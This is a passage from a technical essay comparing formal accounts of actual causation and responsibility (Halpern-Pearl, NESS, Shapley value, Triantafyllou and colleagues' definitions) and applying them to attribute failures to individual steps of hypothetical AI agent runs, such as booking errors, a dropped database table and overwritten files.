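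Beckers also proves that the modified Halpern-Pearl definition is a version of the NESS idea. It still gives different results from his preferred version for single steps, because the two treat the remaining facts differently. The modified definition holds them fixed. If step 4 had booked the right month, the expensive hotel would still have guaranteed failure, so the wrong month was not necessary. In Beckers's version, a set of conditions guarantees an outcome only if the outcome follows whatever values the remaining variables take. If the hotel could have been cheap or expensive, the right month guarantees neither success nor failure, so the wrong month was necessary.

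The philosophers Andreas and Günther also leave the hotel choice open. They keep the equations but delete recorded values until the model no longer settles whether the task failed, then add back the candidate cause. The candidate is a cause if the model then implies failure, and still does whichever other actual values they restore. With all three values deleted, F = E₄ ∨ E₁₁ leaves F undecided. Adding E₄ = 1 makes F = 1, and restoring E₁₁ = 1 does not change that, so step 4 is a cause. Step 11 is a cause for the same reason. The test does not require supposing that the agent booked the right month or a cheaper hotel.

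Their method also handles the purge. Adding the schedule at first makes the loss follow, but once we restore the fact that the purge removed nothing, the loss is undecided again, so step 3 is not a cause. Their final version requires that the candidate's absence not also bring about the outcome, which makes no difference here.

### Whether part of a cause is a cause

Beckers reports that Halpern later suggested treating "part of a cause" as meaning the same as "cause". Every account except the but-for test then counts both booking steps as causes, so those accounts no longer disagree. The change never adds a step that the earlier definitions reject, because Halpern proves that any part of a cause under the modified definition is a cause under both the 2001 and 2005 versions.

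But the modified definition can leave out a step, and rewording doesn't fix that. In Halpern's example, company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Under the modified definition, if 50 kilograms were enough to kill them, the two companies together are the cause and each is part of it. If it took 80, A alone is the cause and B is not part of it. The 2001 and 2005 definitions count B as a cause in the second case, provided A could have dumped an intermediate amount, such as 50 kilograms. The same question arises when an agent with €80 to spare wastes €100 at one step and €60 at another.

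Dyrkolbotn thinks the modified definition gets such cases wrong. In his poisoning example, if Julie could have given nothing, neither the NESS test nor the modified definition counts Jane's half dose as a cause of Bob's death. If Julie is replaced by two people who each give 99% of a lethal dose, Jane becomes part of a cause under the modified definition, although her share of the poison is now smaller. He proposes that anyone who seems to have contributed should count unless some variable shows that something blocked the contribution. That seems right for agents' logs too. A record that a purge removed no rows is evidence that something blocked the purge's contribution, but the fact that another step spent more is not.

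A step can also fail to count as part of a cause because it depends on an earlier one. Suppose the hotel broke the budget only because the June fare was higher than the May fare. Then E₁₁ = E₄, and booking the right month would have prevented both violations. Step 4 is a but-for cause, so AC3 excludes the pair, and step 11 is no longer part of any cause. Beckers discusses a harsher example from Rosenberg and Glymour, in which a gang leader orders his obedient gang to join him in shooting someone, and any one of the shots would have been fatal. The modified definition makes the leader the only cause of the death, which Rosenberg and Glymour call morally intolerable. This verdict is easier to accept when the goal is to repair an agent, because correcting step 4 would have been enough to prevent both violations.

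The result can also depend on how the script works. Suppose it returns one of three codes: wrong dates only, over budget only, or both. In the actual run it returns "both", so the other two codes are absent. Holding those two absent and correcting step 4 makes the script return no violation, so F = 0. Step 4 is then a cause by itself under the modified definition, and so is step 11. Halpern gets this result for a forest fire by adding variables for "match only", "lightning only" and "both". Still, the agent did the same things in both versions of the booking, so it would be odd to give much weight to the difference between a cause and part of a cause.

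A script that stops at the first violation instead produces a case of preemption. If it checks the dates first, it never checks the budget, and the log shows this. Let B be 1 if the script finds the trip over budget, so that B = E₁₁ ∧ ¬E₄ and F = E₄ ∨ B. With B held at its actual value of 0, step 4 is the only cause of the failure. If the script checks the budget first, step 11 is the only cause. The order of the checks determines which step is the cause, not the order of the agent's steps.

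When the script checks everything, the modified definition groups the two errors into a single cause. From this grouping, a developer can see that the task will still fail if only one error is corrected, which they couldn't see if each error were just called a cause. The pair is a minimal repair set, a smallest set of steps whose joint correction turns the failure into a success. In a model that contains only the errors and the outcome, the causes under the modified definition are exactly these sets.

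### Degree of responsibility and the Shapley value

None of these verdicts ranks one booking error above the other. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, introduced a graded measure because it seemed to them that a voter in an 11–0 election is less responsible for the result than a voter in a 6–5 one, although each is a cause under the 2001 definition. Their degree of responsibility is

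1 / (k + 1)

where k is the smallest number of other variables one has to change before the outcome depends on the candidate. If the candidate is not a cause, the degree is 0. In the 6–5 election every winning vote is already decisive, so k = 0 and the degree is 1. In the 11–0 election, five other voters have to switch first, so the degree is 1/6. Chockler (2016), in *Causality and Responsibility for Formal Verification and Beyond*, says that the measure matches, at a qualitative level, how people allocate responsibility.

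For the bookings, the failure depends on either error, the hotel or the month, only after the other is corrected. So k = 1 for each step, and both have a degree of 1/2.

The Shapley value comes from the theory of cooperative games, in which a group of players earns something together and has to divide it. *Tractable Responsibility Measures for Ontology-Mediated Query Answering* (2025) describes it as the only division that satisfies a small set of natural axioms, which Lloyd Shapley published in 1953. Here the players are the errors. Let v(C) be 1 if the task fails when the agent makes only the errors in the set C, and 0 if it succeeds. Start with a faultless run and add the errors one at a time, in some order π. If Pᵢ(π) is the set of errors that come before error i in that order, the share of error i among n errors is

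φᵢ = (1/n!) Σ [v(Pᵢ(π) ∪ {i}) − v(Pᵢ(π))]

where the sum runs over all n! orders. The bracket is 1 when adding error i turns success into failure, so φᵢ is the fraction of orders in which error i does this. With two errors that are each enough, the first one added always makes the difference. Each comes first in one of the two orders, so each gets 1/2.

These orders have nothing to do with time. If we added the errors only in the order the agent made them, step 4 would get the whole share and step 11 would get 0. Averaging over both orders gives the two steps equal shares. *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), which applies the Shapley value to single actions at particular times, lists the properties that follow: the shares add up to the whole, actions with identical contributions get equal shares, an action that contributes nothing gets 0, and the shares for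 a weighted sum of games are the same weighted sum of the shares for each game.

The two measures agree on the bookings but not on the purge. The scheduled purge and the drop would each have deleted the data alone, so each step has a Shapley value of 1/2, even though the purge deleted nothing. The degree of responsibility is 0 for step 3, because step 3 is not a cause. For step 9, which corresponds to Suzy's throw, it depends on whether Billy's stone may be held at its actual miss. Chockler and Halpern give Suzy 1/2 and Billy 0, because Suzy's throw becomes decisive once Billy does not throw. Taken literally, their definition would give Suzy 1, since holding Billy's stone at its miss changes nothing from what happened. They suggest that one may want to exclude the situation in which Billy throws at an intact bottle and misses, because it contradicts the assumption that he never misses.

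Baier, Funke and Majumdar (2021), in *A Game-Theoretic Account of Responsibility Allocation*, accept equal shares of responsibility for Suzy and Billy. They compare the pair to two assassins who shoot the same person without knowing of each other, and would hold both responsible even if physics determines which bullet arrives first. This view is reasonable for assassins and suits a developer who wants to remove dangerous habits from an agent, but it does not help someone who wants to know which command deleted the table.

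### Three errors, three rankings

The measures also come apart without any preemption. Suppose the budget has a little more room. The agent books the wrong month at step 4, chooses an expensive hotel at step 7 and rents an unnecessary car at step 11. The budget would have covered the hotel or the car, but not both. Then

F = E₄ ∨ (E₇ ∧ E₁₁)

and all three errors are present. The but-for test again names no single step. The NESS test counts all three, because the wrong month is enough alone, and the hotel and the car are enough together. To rescue the task, the agent has to get the month right and also drop either the hotel or the car. The minimal repair sets are therefore {4, 7} and {4, 11}, which are also the causes under the modified definition.

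Every step has a degree of responsibility of 1/2, because correcting one other step is enough to make the failure depend on it (k = 1). If the hotel is corrected, the failure depends on the month. If the month is corrected, the failure depends on both the hotel and the car, since the trip goes over budget only when both are included.

For the Shapley value there are six orders to go through.

| Order in which the errors are added | Error that turns success into failure |
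|---|---|
| 4, 7, 11 | 4 |
| 4, 11, 7 | 4 |
| 7, 4, 11 | 4 |
| 11, 4, 7 | 4 |
| 7, 11, 4 | 11 |
| 11, 7, 4 | 7 |

Step 4 changes the outcome in four of the six orderings, so it gets 2/3, and steps 7 and 11 get 1/6 each. Starting from the failed run and correcting the errors one at a time gives the same numbers.

Another rule divides responsibility equally within each minimal cause and then averages over the minimal causes. Step 4 gets half the responsibility in both {4, 7} and {4, 11}, so its average is 1/2. Steps 7 and 11 each get half in one cause and none in the other, so each averages 1/4.

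| Measure | Step 4 | Step 7 | Step 11 | What the number reflects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Degree of responsibility | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 | How few other corrections would make this error decisive |
| Shapley value | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | How often this error is the one that tips the task into failure |
| Average over minimal causes | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | How large a share this error has in the smallest repairs |

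Chockler and Halpern's measure uses only the shortest way of making a step decisive, so it doesn't reflect that step 4 has two such ways, through the hotel or through the car, while each of the others has only one. Baier and colleagues make the same criticism using a three-player coin game in which players 1 and 3 could together have prevented the outcome, and so could players 2 and 3. All three players have a degree of responsibility of 1/2, although player 3 belongs to both groups. *Backward Responsibility in Transition Systems Beyond Safety* (2025) gives a more extreme comparison. A measure based on the smallest group ranks a state that can change the result in one group of three above a state that can do so in hundreds of groups of four, and the Shapley value reverses that order.

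The complaint is justified when deciding what to repair first, because every successful repair of the trip includes step 4 and a tie hides this. The other two measures both rank step 4 above step 7, but its score is four times as high by the Shapley value and twice as high by the average. These ratios come from two ways of counting combinations of errors and don't measure how much more harm the wrong month did.

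The degree of responsibility does distinguish two cases that the Shapley value does not. If the script fails the task only when both the month and the budget are wrong, correcting either step would save the task, so each step has a degree of 1, compared with 1/2 when either error is enough. Each step's Shapley value is 1/2 in both cases, because the only change is that the second error added causes the failure instead of the first. A developer who sees only the Shapley values cannot tell whether correcting one step would have saved the task.

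### Why more errors mean lower scores

Suppose the agent also books the trip for the wrong traveller, which is enough by itself to fail the task. With the wrong month and the over-budget hotel from the first example, that makes three such errors, so each step's score falls from 1/2 to 1/3 on all three measures. With ten such errors, it would be 1/10.

The degree of responsibility falls because one has to correct nine other errors before the tenth matters, while the Shapley value falls because the shares have to add up to 1. The two scores differ in a 1001–0 election, for example. Each voter's degree of responsibility is 1/501, because 500 others have to switch before that voter's vote is decisive. If the winning votes are the players, each has a Shapley value of 1/1001.

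A low score therefore doesn't mean an error is harmless. The wrong month is as serious in a run with ten fatal errors as in a run where it is the only one, and the task cannot succeed until the agent corrects it. A developer who reviewed only steps scoring above 0.2 would find the error in the run with one and miss all ten in the other. The scores can rank steps within one trajectory, but they are poor for comparing steps from different trajectories.

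The scores also depend on how broadly the failure is defined. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) discusses the expectation that, under certain conditions, responsibility for a broader outcome should be no lower than for a narrower outcome it includes. The two bookings don't fit this expectation. Step 4 scores 1 when the failure is that the trip has the wrong dates, because it is the only cause, but its score falls to 1/2 when the failure is that the trip has the wrong dates or costs too much.

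## An agent that would have repeated the harmful action

Both booking errors are in the log because both happened, but other backup causes never happen and so are never logged. Suppose an agent drops the customer table at step 9. If something had stopped it, it might have issued the same command at step 10, but it had no reason to once the table was gone. This is early preemption, with the agent's own policy as the backup cause.

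Triantafyllou and colleagues (2022) study such a case. An assassin has two opportunities to poison a victim's water, at times t − 2 and t − 1, and the victim dines at time t. Her policy is to poison the water unless it is already poisoned. She poisons it at t − 2 and does nothing at t − 1, and the victim dies. Let A₁ and A₂ be 1 if she poisons the water at the first and second opportunity, and let K be 1 if the victim dies. Then

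A₁ = 1

A₂ = ¬A₁

K = A₁ ∨ A₂

so the actual values are A₁ = 1, A₂ = 0 and K = 1. These are the equations for Suzy and Billy in early preemption, with the assassin in both roles.

If A₁ is set to 0, A₂ becomes 1 and the victim still dies, so the first poisoning fails the but-for test. Saving the victim requires both variables to be 0. In the version of the test that allows sets of actions, the cause of death is therefore that the assassin poisoned the water at t − 2 and did not poison it at t − 1. Her inaction at t − 1 counts as part of the cause, even though "correcting" it means setting A₂ to 0, the value it already had, to prevent a poisoning that never took place.

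The modified Halpern-Pearl definition gives a better answer. If we hold A₂ at its actual value of 0, setting A₁ to 0 gives K = 0, so the first poisoning is a cause by itself. The later inaction is only part of the witness.

The two verdicts differ because of the continuation. If it is frozen, the assassin does nothing at t − 1, as she actually did, and the first poisoning passes even the but-for test. It also passes if the continuation is ideal, since she should leave the water alone at t − 1. She carries out the backup poisoning only if her policy is rerun.

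A language-model agent is rarely certain to repeat a mistake, but over a long task it may have many chances to do so. Suppose it would have n further opportunities and would make the mistake with probability p at each, independently. Correcting the original step then lowers the probability of failure only to 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is 0.83 when p = 0.3 and n = 5.

### Information states

Triantafyllou and colleagues use information states to explain what is wrong with the but-for answer. An agent's information state is the information its policy uses to choose an action. At t − 1, the assassin left the water alone because it was already poisoned. In the situation that saves the victim, she would see clean water. Her actual inaction was a response to different circumstances, so it should not count as part of the cause.

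They turn this into a requirement called counterfactual eligibility, under which an action can be part of a cause only if the agent has the same information state in the situation the witness describes as it had when it actually took the action. The first poisoning meets the requirement because nothing earlier has changed. The later inaction does not, so it belongs in the witness.

Their other requirement comes from a story about a bodyguard. At t − 2 he can put an antidote in the victim's water or wine. The assassin sees which he chooses, and at t − 1 she poisons one of the drinks. The antidote works only if it is in the same drink as the poison. He puts the antidote in the water, she poisons the wine, and the victim dies.

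The assassin's choice is a but-for cause, because the antidote was in the water and would have made poison there harmless. The bodyguard's choice is not a but-for cause, because if he had put the antidote in the wine, the assassin would have poisoned the water. But the modified Halpern-Pearl definition also counts his choice as a cause, because the victim would have lived if he had put the antidote in the wine and the poison had stayed there.

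Triantafyllou and colleagues find this counterintuitive, because the bodyguard had no control over whether the victim died. They trace the result to AC3, which requires the cause to be minimal but does not require this of the witness. The witness for the bodyguard's choice includes the assassin's choice, which is already a cause on its own. They therefore require the cause and the witness to be minimal together. Changing the assassin's choice alone saves the victim, so the combination of both choices is not minimal.

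Halpern had discussed a similar case, in which the assassin poisons the victim's coffee only because the bodyguard has put an antidote in it, perhaps to make the bodyguard look good. The victim survives, and all three Halpern-Pearl definitions count the antidote as a cause of the survival. Halpern avoids this result by allowing only witnesses that are at least as normal as the actual events. A world where the assassin poisons the coffee without the antidote contradicts the story, so it is not an allowed witness.

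That restriction rules out too much in the story of the water and the wine. Whether we change the bodyguard's choice or the assassin's, the victim survives only if the poison and the antidote are in the same drink. An assassin who wants to kill and has seen the antidote would poison the other drink, so both witnesses are abnormal and, under the restriction, the death has no cause. The same problem arises for any agent with a deterministic policy. Changing any one of its actions describes something it would not have done in that position, so if departing from the policy disqualified a witness, none of its steps could cause anything.

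### The definition clause by clause

Triantafyllou and colleagues propose a definition that starts from a but-for cause, which may contain several actions, and divides it into a cause and a witness.

- AC1: the actions in the cause and the witness together form a but-for cause, and changing them to the chosen values removes the outcome.
- AC2: for every action in the cause, the agent's information state is the same in the changed situation as in the actual one.
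- AC3: for every action in the witness, the information state is different.

AC1 includes the minimality requirement that excludes the bodyguard, and AC2 is the counterfactual eligibility requirement. The witness may give an action a value it did not actually have, which the modified Halpern-Pearl definition does not allow.

| Account | Cause of death with two chances to poison | Cause of death with the bodyguard |
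|---|---|---|
| But-for test, policy rerun | First poisoning and later inaction, as a pair | Assassin's choice |
| Modified Halpern-Pearl | First poisoning | Assassin's choice; also bodyguard's choice |
| Triantafyllou and colleagues | First poisoning | Assassin's choice |

The new definition gives the expected answer in both stories. Applying it to a language-model agent requires deciding what the agent's information state is. A natural choice is the information visible to the policy just before each action, after any truncation of the context or retrieval from memory. *Of Errors and Echoes* (2026) records this information to assess individual actions of agents that use tools.

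An agent's context usually contains its own earlier actions, so changing one of them changes the information state at every later step. With a single agent, the definition will therefore identify only the earliest step in each minimal but-for set and move the others to the witness.

This is right for the assassin but doubtful for the two bookings. The wrong month at step 4 becomes the cause, and the over-budget hotel at step 11 becomes part of the witness. The hotel gets this lesser role because the agent's context would have shown a May fare instead of a June one, even if the agent would have booked the same hotel.

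Triantafyllou and colleagues' definition handles the purge worse. It allows only actions in the witness, so an investigator cannot hold fixed the fact that the purge removed nothing. Averting the failure therefore requires changing both step 3, which scheduled the purge, and step 9, which dropped the table. Because step 3 comes first, the definition names it as the cause, even though it was preempted. If the scheduling command had dropped out of the context by step 9 and left no trace in it, the cause would include both steps. The verdict would then depend on the length of the context window, which seems irrelevant to what deleted the table.

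Limiting the information state to whatever affects the agent's choice would avoid this dependence. The definition would then count steps 3 and 9 as a joint cause, but it still would not identify step 9 alone as the cause. The definition handles a backup that comes from the agent's later decisions, but it cannot take into account that a process already under way never finished.

### How often the definitions disagree in a card game

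Triantafyllou and colleagues used a team version of the card game Goofspiel to see how much the two requirements matter. Each of four players starts with cards numbered 1 to N. In every round, a prize card turns up, all four players play a card at once, and the team with the higher total wins points equal to the prize. After N rounds, the team with more points wins. One team is two agents that follow fixed rules. The other team plays partly at random and counts as part of the environment. A player's information state is the cards in its hand, the current prize and whether its team is winning.

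For each N from 4 to 8, the experiment used 50 games that the two agents failed to win. The search for causes was exhaustive up to a limit of four actions for the cause and witness combined. The definitions differ on one five-round game in which the prizes came up in descending order, every player matched every prize, and the result was a 0–0 draw. The agents could have won if the second agent had changed both its opening 5 and the 4 it played next. These two plays are a joint cause under the but-for test, but only the opening 5 is a cause under the new definition, because keeping that card would have given the agent a different hand in the second round.

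In six-round games, the two agents take a total of 12 actions. In at least half of these games, the but-for test included three or more ineligible actions in a cause, and the modified Halpern-Pearl definition included two or more. The modified definition also broke the minimality requirement at least four times in most games, which typically had 13 or more causes. The but-for test never breaks this requirement because it has no witness that could be too large.

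They then corrected the violations and recalculated each agent's responsibility. In the most affected game, the changes in the two agents' scores added up to between 50% and 112%, depending on the scoring method. Correcting eligibility had the largest effect on the method based on Chockler and Halpern's measure, but correcting minimality changed that method's scores in only one of the 250 games.

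The new definition satisfies both requirements by construction, so the experiment can't show which definition is right. It does show that the definitions often disagree in ordinary play, and that the disagreement can matter a lot for responsibility. The experiment also assumes that the investigator knows the agents' policies and all the noise in the game.

### Half the responsibility for trying twice

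The version of the degree of responsibility in these experiments applies to agents. An agent's score is the largest value of

m / k

over all combinations of cause and witness, where m is the number of its own actions in the cause and k is the number of actions in the cause and witness together. If the assassin's policy were to poison the water only at t − 2, the first poisoning would be a but-for cause and her score would be 1. With her actual policy, the witness also includes her inaction at t − 1, so her score is 1/2. She did the same things in both cases, and her score is lower only because she would have tried again. With ten opportunities it would be 1/10.

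Chockler and Halpern's original formula gives a score of 1, because it counts only variables whose values have to change, and A₂ is already 0. The lower score comes from also counting variables that keep their values.

Someone could object that an assassin with this policy would never leave clean water alone. If we therefore can't suppose that she does so at t − 1, the first poisoning is no longer a cause and its score is 0, because there is no other supposition to use in its place. Suzy would still score 1/2 if we ruled out Billy's miss for the same kind of reason, because we could suppose instead that he does not throw.

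Triantafyllou and colleagues leave the agent's own actions in the witness out of k, to prevent an agent from reducing its responsibility by adopting a policy that would make more mistakes. The assassin's ratio becomes 1/(2 − 1) = 1, the same as if she would have tried only once. They also average over all combinations of cause and witness instead of taking the largest ratio, using weights that the investigator chooses. The weights can count each cause once, or they can favor causes with several alternative actions or witnesses, or changes that would have improved the score more.

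In the drawn five-round game, considering more of this information shifts responsibility from the first agent to the second. The second agent could have improved the result on its own by opening with any of three other cards, compared with two for the first. The largest ratio alone would not reflect this difference.

The new scores do not rank the steps of a single agent. When every action belongs to the same agent, leaving its witness actions out of k makes every ratio 1, so the agent always scores 1 for a failure it caused. Treating each step as a separate agent would produce a ranking, but it would undo the correction, which works only because the score belongs to the assassin rather than to either of her actions. The action at t − 1 would then belong to a different agent and count in k again, so the first poisoning would again score 1/2.

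### Faster search and divided effects

Exhaustive search soon becomes impractical. In *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs*, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2023) keep the same definition of a cause but search for causes with a tree. Along each branch, the search picks a time, then an agent, then an action different from the one the agent would take given the changes already made. In the poisoning example, once a branch has removed the first poisoning, the assassin would poison the water at t − 1, so not poisoning it then becomes an available change. When a set of changes reverses the outcome, the search discards larger sets that contain it. Among the remaining branches, it explores those that have scored well more often.

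The new method was tested on three card games, Goofspiel, Euchre and Spades. With ten cards per player, it needed at most 420,000 simulated steps to find the exact scores in Euchre and 350,000 in Spades. Exhaustive search of a single game could take more than 10 billion steps in Euchre and 6.2 billion in Spades. But the new method uses the m/k score, so it still halves the assassin's responsibility.

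Those results assume that the noise is known. When it was unknown, Triantafyllou and Radanovic drew ten possible settings of the noise that fit the recorded game and averaged the scores. In more than 75% of runs, no agent's score was off by more than 0.25. More searching would not always remove the error, because a record of what players did may not determine what they would have done otherwise. This limitation is serious when the backup is an action the agent never took.

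A later method measures how much of an action's effect passes through subsequent decisions. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, apply it to a simulated patient whom a clinician and an AI assistant treat together. The treatment fails, but it would have succeeded with an estimated probability of 82% if the clinician had overridden the assistant at step 10. The method attributes 45.6% of this effect to how the clinician and the assistant would have responded afterward, and the rest to changes in the patient's condition.

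For the assassin, every term in the same calculation is zero. Removing the first poisoning has no total effect, because she poisons the water later. The part that passes through her later action is zero because the victim still dies if she is made to poison the water twice. The remaining part, which compares a victim poisoned twice with a victim poisoned only at t − 1, is also zero. But if we freeze her later inaction, removing the first poisoning changes K from 1 to 0, the largest possible effect. The paper defines this frozen effect, but its formula for dividing up the total does not use it. A developer who looked only at that formula's results would find no sign that the first poisoning mattered.

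### Whether persistence should change the ranking

Nobody has settled whether an agent's readiness to repeat an action should affect the rank of the step it took. One reason to lower the rank is that correcting the step alone would not have helped. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) bases blame partly on how much more likely an action made the outcome than an alternative would have. If the assassin is certain to poison the water at t − 1, the probability of death is 1 whether or not the assassin also poisons it at t − 2. The blame for the first poisoning, compared with not poisoning the water at t − 2, is therefore 0.

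*Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) argues that an agent should first minimize the probability of a bad outcome, and only then the probability of causing it. If the agent would have repeated the harmful action, refraining once would change which action killed the victim without making the death less likely.

The comparison changes if the alternative is to refrain both times. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018) describes a person at a lever who is not to blame for five deaths that would have occurred whatever he did. The assassin does not have this excuse, because her victim would have lived if she had left the water alone both times. *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making* (2025) holds an agent responsible for an outcome if, at some decision leading to it, the agent had a strategy that would have prevented the outcome.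 The assassin had such a strategy at t − 2, although her policy was never to use it.

Whether she had such a strategy depends on whether she counts as one agent over time. Kerkhove, Alechina and Dastani (2025), in *Causes and Strategies in Multiagent Systems*, connect causes with strategies, assuming that everyone outside the group under examination acts as the causal model prescribes. Under that assumption, the assassin at t − 2 can save the victim if she and the assassin at t − 1 are the same agent, but not otherwise.

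One can also argue that persistence makes matters worse. *Counterfactual Reasoning for Causal Responsibility Attribution in Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems* scores an agent's whole strategy. With a single agent, the score is the probability of the outcome under that strategy minus the lowest probability the agent could have achieved. Suppose the assassin poisons clean water with probability 1/2 at each opportunity. Her score is 1/2 with one opportunity and 3/4 with two. If she is certain to poison clean water, it is 1. But these scores apply to her strategy, so they don't mean that the first poisoning contributed more to the outcome when she was more determined.

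The most defensible choice is to treat the agent's willingness to repeat the step as a fact about its policy that doesn't change whether the step counts as a cause. The poisoner's first act put the poison in the water, whatever she would have done later. Some writers would go further and call that act a switch between two routes to the same death, but even on that view her later intentions did not cause the poisoning.

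In a ranking meant to guide repairs, however, the low score for correcting one step is accurate. If an agent would drop the customer table again at step 10, replacing its command at step 9 will not save the data. The developer has to change the policy, or block the command whenever the agent tries it.

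## Two writes to one file

Most of the cases so far had two possible outcomes, failure or no failure. But a file can be wrong in several ways, and whether each step counts as a cause may depend on how finely an investigator distinguishes them.

Suppose an agent is testing a website's blocklist, a file of internet addresses the site blocks. At step 4 it writes a test address, A, to the file. At step 9 it writes a different one, B, and never clears the file afterward. The file should be empty when the agent finishes, so a release check fails the task.

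*Productive Actual Causation* (Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) describes two clients who each send a write to a file server, and two steps of one agent can have the same structure. Let X₁ be 1 if step 4 writes to the file, and X₂ be 1 if step 9 does. Y is the file's final content, which is A or B if only one step writes and nothing if neither does. If both write, the content depends on whether the tool keeps the first write and refuses the second, overwrites the first with the second, or merges them.

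| Tool's rule | Final content | Without step 4 | Without step 9 | Cause of the final content |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lock | A | B | A | Step 4 |
| Overwrite | B | B | A | Step 9 |
| Merge | A and B | B | A | Both steps |

The but-for test gives all of these verdicts when one step is removed and the other is left as recorded. Under locking, removing step 4 lets B into the file, while removing step 9 changes nothing. Step 9 doesn't become a cause of the file containing A even if we suppose that step 4 never happened, because step 9 would then have put B in the file. Under overwriting, removing step 9 leaves A in the file, while removing step 4 changes nothing. Under merging, removing either step takes one address out of the file, so both steps pass the test.

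The release check tests only whether the file is empty. Let E be 1 if the file is not empty and 0 if it is. Then E = X₁ ∨ X₂ under all three rules, which is symmetric overdetermination, as with the two booking errors. Neither write passes the but-for test, but each is part of a cause under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition. Lee and Bareinboim apply their own definition and three rivals, and all four give the same result in each of these cases. The results differ between cases only because of the tool's rule and how the outcome is described.

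Recording the file's content distinguishes the two steps only because they write different addresses. If both write A, then under either locking or overwriting, removing either step alone leaves the content the same, and the case is symmetric again. The investigator would have to record which step's write is in the file, perhaps by checking when the file last changed.

### Outcomes that a later step can undo

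Overwriting is rare in the philosophers' examples because physical preemption is usually irreversible. Billy's stone can't restore the window and break it again, and Lee and Bareinboim note that Suzy would not be the cause if it could. An agent can change a file, database row or configuration setting repeatedly, and only the last value remains.

Overwriting qualifies the earlier rule that a later step cannot cause a failure that has already happened. The rule holds for a payment or a sent email. But when a file is overwritten, step 4 makes it wrong immediately and it stays wrong, yet step 9 alone explains the address in it at the end. This also differs from ordinary late preemption, because the write at step 4 took effect before step 9 erased it. If the website had loaded the blocklist at step 6, it would have started turning away visitors from A, and step 4 would be the cause of that, whatever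 the agent did at step 9.

### How finely to describe the outcome

Describing the outcome in more detail separated the two writes, but with enough detail, almost every step seems to be a cause. Philosophers call an outcome fragile if a slight difference in its time or manner would make it a different outcome. Suppose Y includes the time, to the second, when the file last changed. A slow search at step 7 is then a but-for cause of Y. Lewis's theory of influence had the same difficulty.

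Lee and Bareinboim answer that this worry comes from confusing how detailed a model is with how detailed a question is. Someone who asks why a bottle shattered wants to know why it shattered rather than stayed whole, so every way of shattering belongs under one value. The search did cause the file to change at 10:42:07 rather than forty seconds earlier, but the question was not about timing. They borrow this idea from Schaffer, who holds that a causal claim has two tacit contrasts, one between the cause and an alternative event and one between the effect and an alternative effect.

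The answer seems right, but someone still has to choose the question. The obvious source is the test the agent failed, but the release check here cannot distinguish between the two writes. A developer who wants to know which step left the address in the file needs a more detailed question. Hall has called it "plainly silly" to make causation relative to a model. Lee and Bareinboim consider it a strength, because it turns a dispute about causes into one about which model better represents what happened.

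### A choice between two plans that both fail

Some disagreements remain even when everyone accepts the same description of the outcome. Suppose an agent has to deliver a very large report, and at step 2 it chooses email over the customer's upload form. The mail server rejects the report because of its size. The form has a size limit too, and would also have rejected it. Let C be 1 if the agent chooses email, M be 1 if the mail server rejects the report, U be 1 if the form rejects it, and F be 1 if the customer never gets it. Then

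M = C

U = ¬C

F = M ∨ U

and the actual values are C = 1, M = 1, U = 0 and F = 1.

The agent's choice of email is a switch, a step that selects between two routes to the same failure. In the standard example, an engineer sends a train down the left-hand track instead of the right, but the tracks meet again, so the train arrives either way. Beckers and Vennekens write in *A Principled Approach to Defining Actual Causation* that most people agree flipping the switch did not cause the arrival. By the same reasoning, choosing email did not cause the failed delivery.

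Under the modified Halpern-Pearl definition, however, the choice is a cause, because the report would have arrived if the agent had chosen the form and the form had not rejected it. If we hold U at its actual value of 0 and set C to 0, then M = 0 and F = 0.

That verdict depends on having separate variables for the two rejections. Beckers discusses a model of the railway in which a single variable records which track the train takes, if any. In that model, Halpern and Pearl's 2005 definition does not count the engineer's action as a cause. The modified definition gives the same result for the agent's choice if M and U are replaced with one variable whose values are "rejected by email", "rejected by the form" and "not rejected". Changing the agent's choice moves this variable from one rejection to the other, so F stays at 1, and holding the variable fixed blocks the only route from the choice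 to the outcome. It would be odd if splitting one variable into two were enough to make step 2 a cause.

### Production with a condition for switches

Accounts based on production look for a chain of events that transmitted the step's influence to the outcome. Beckers and Vennekens proposed one in 2018 that also deals with switches. Each link in their chain is a necessary element of a set of actual conditions sufficient for the next, as in the NESS test, and those conditions must be in place no later than the event they bring about. If such a chain leads from a step to an outcome, the step produces the outcome. The step is a cause if

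- it produces the outcome, and
- in the situation without the step, its absence does not produce the same outcome.

They prove that an outcome depends on a step, in the but-for sense, exactly when the step produces the outcome and its absence would produce the opposite outcome. Their definition keeps the first condition but weakens the second, so the step's absence no longer has to produce the opposite outcome.

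Choosing email leads to the failed delivery through the mail server, and not choosing email would have led to it through the form. The choice therefore does not meet the condition on absence, called asymmetry, and is not a cause.

They use timing to handle late preemption. Their model specifies only that each stone arrives if someone throws it and that the window breaks if either stone arrives. Billy's stone arrives after the window has broken, so his throw did not produce the break. Suzy's throw is a cause because it produced the break and her not throwing would not have produced it.

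They reject the usual equation, BH = B ∧ ¬SH, because Suzy's stone is no part of the mechanism that carries Billy's stone to the window. With that equation, their definition gives the wrong answer. If Suzy doesn't throw, her stone doesn't hit, so Billy's does, and the window breaks. Her not throwing then produces the break, so by asymmetry her throw doesn't count as a cause. Lee and Bareinboim mark the 2018 definition as failing on preemption for this reason, but the criticism applies only to a version without times.

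Times are easy to use with agents' logs, which usually have timestamps. But the investigator must also decide when the outcome happened. Suppose step 4 writes to the blocklist and step 9 overwrites what it wrote. If the outcome is that the file became non-empty, it happened at step 4, and step 9 came too late to produce it. If the outcome is what the release check finds at the end, both writes came in time and produced it.

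### Comparing the routes

Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, handles late preemption using the standard equations, without reference to times. He accepts that his earlier definition with Vennekens gives the wrong result for late preemption under those equations, and he weakens the asymmetry condition. Under the resulting definition, a step is a cause if it produces the outcome along some path, and some alternative to it would not produce the outcome along that path or any part of it.

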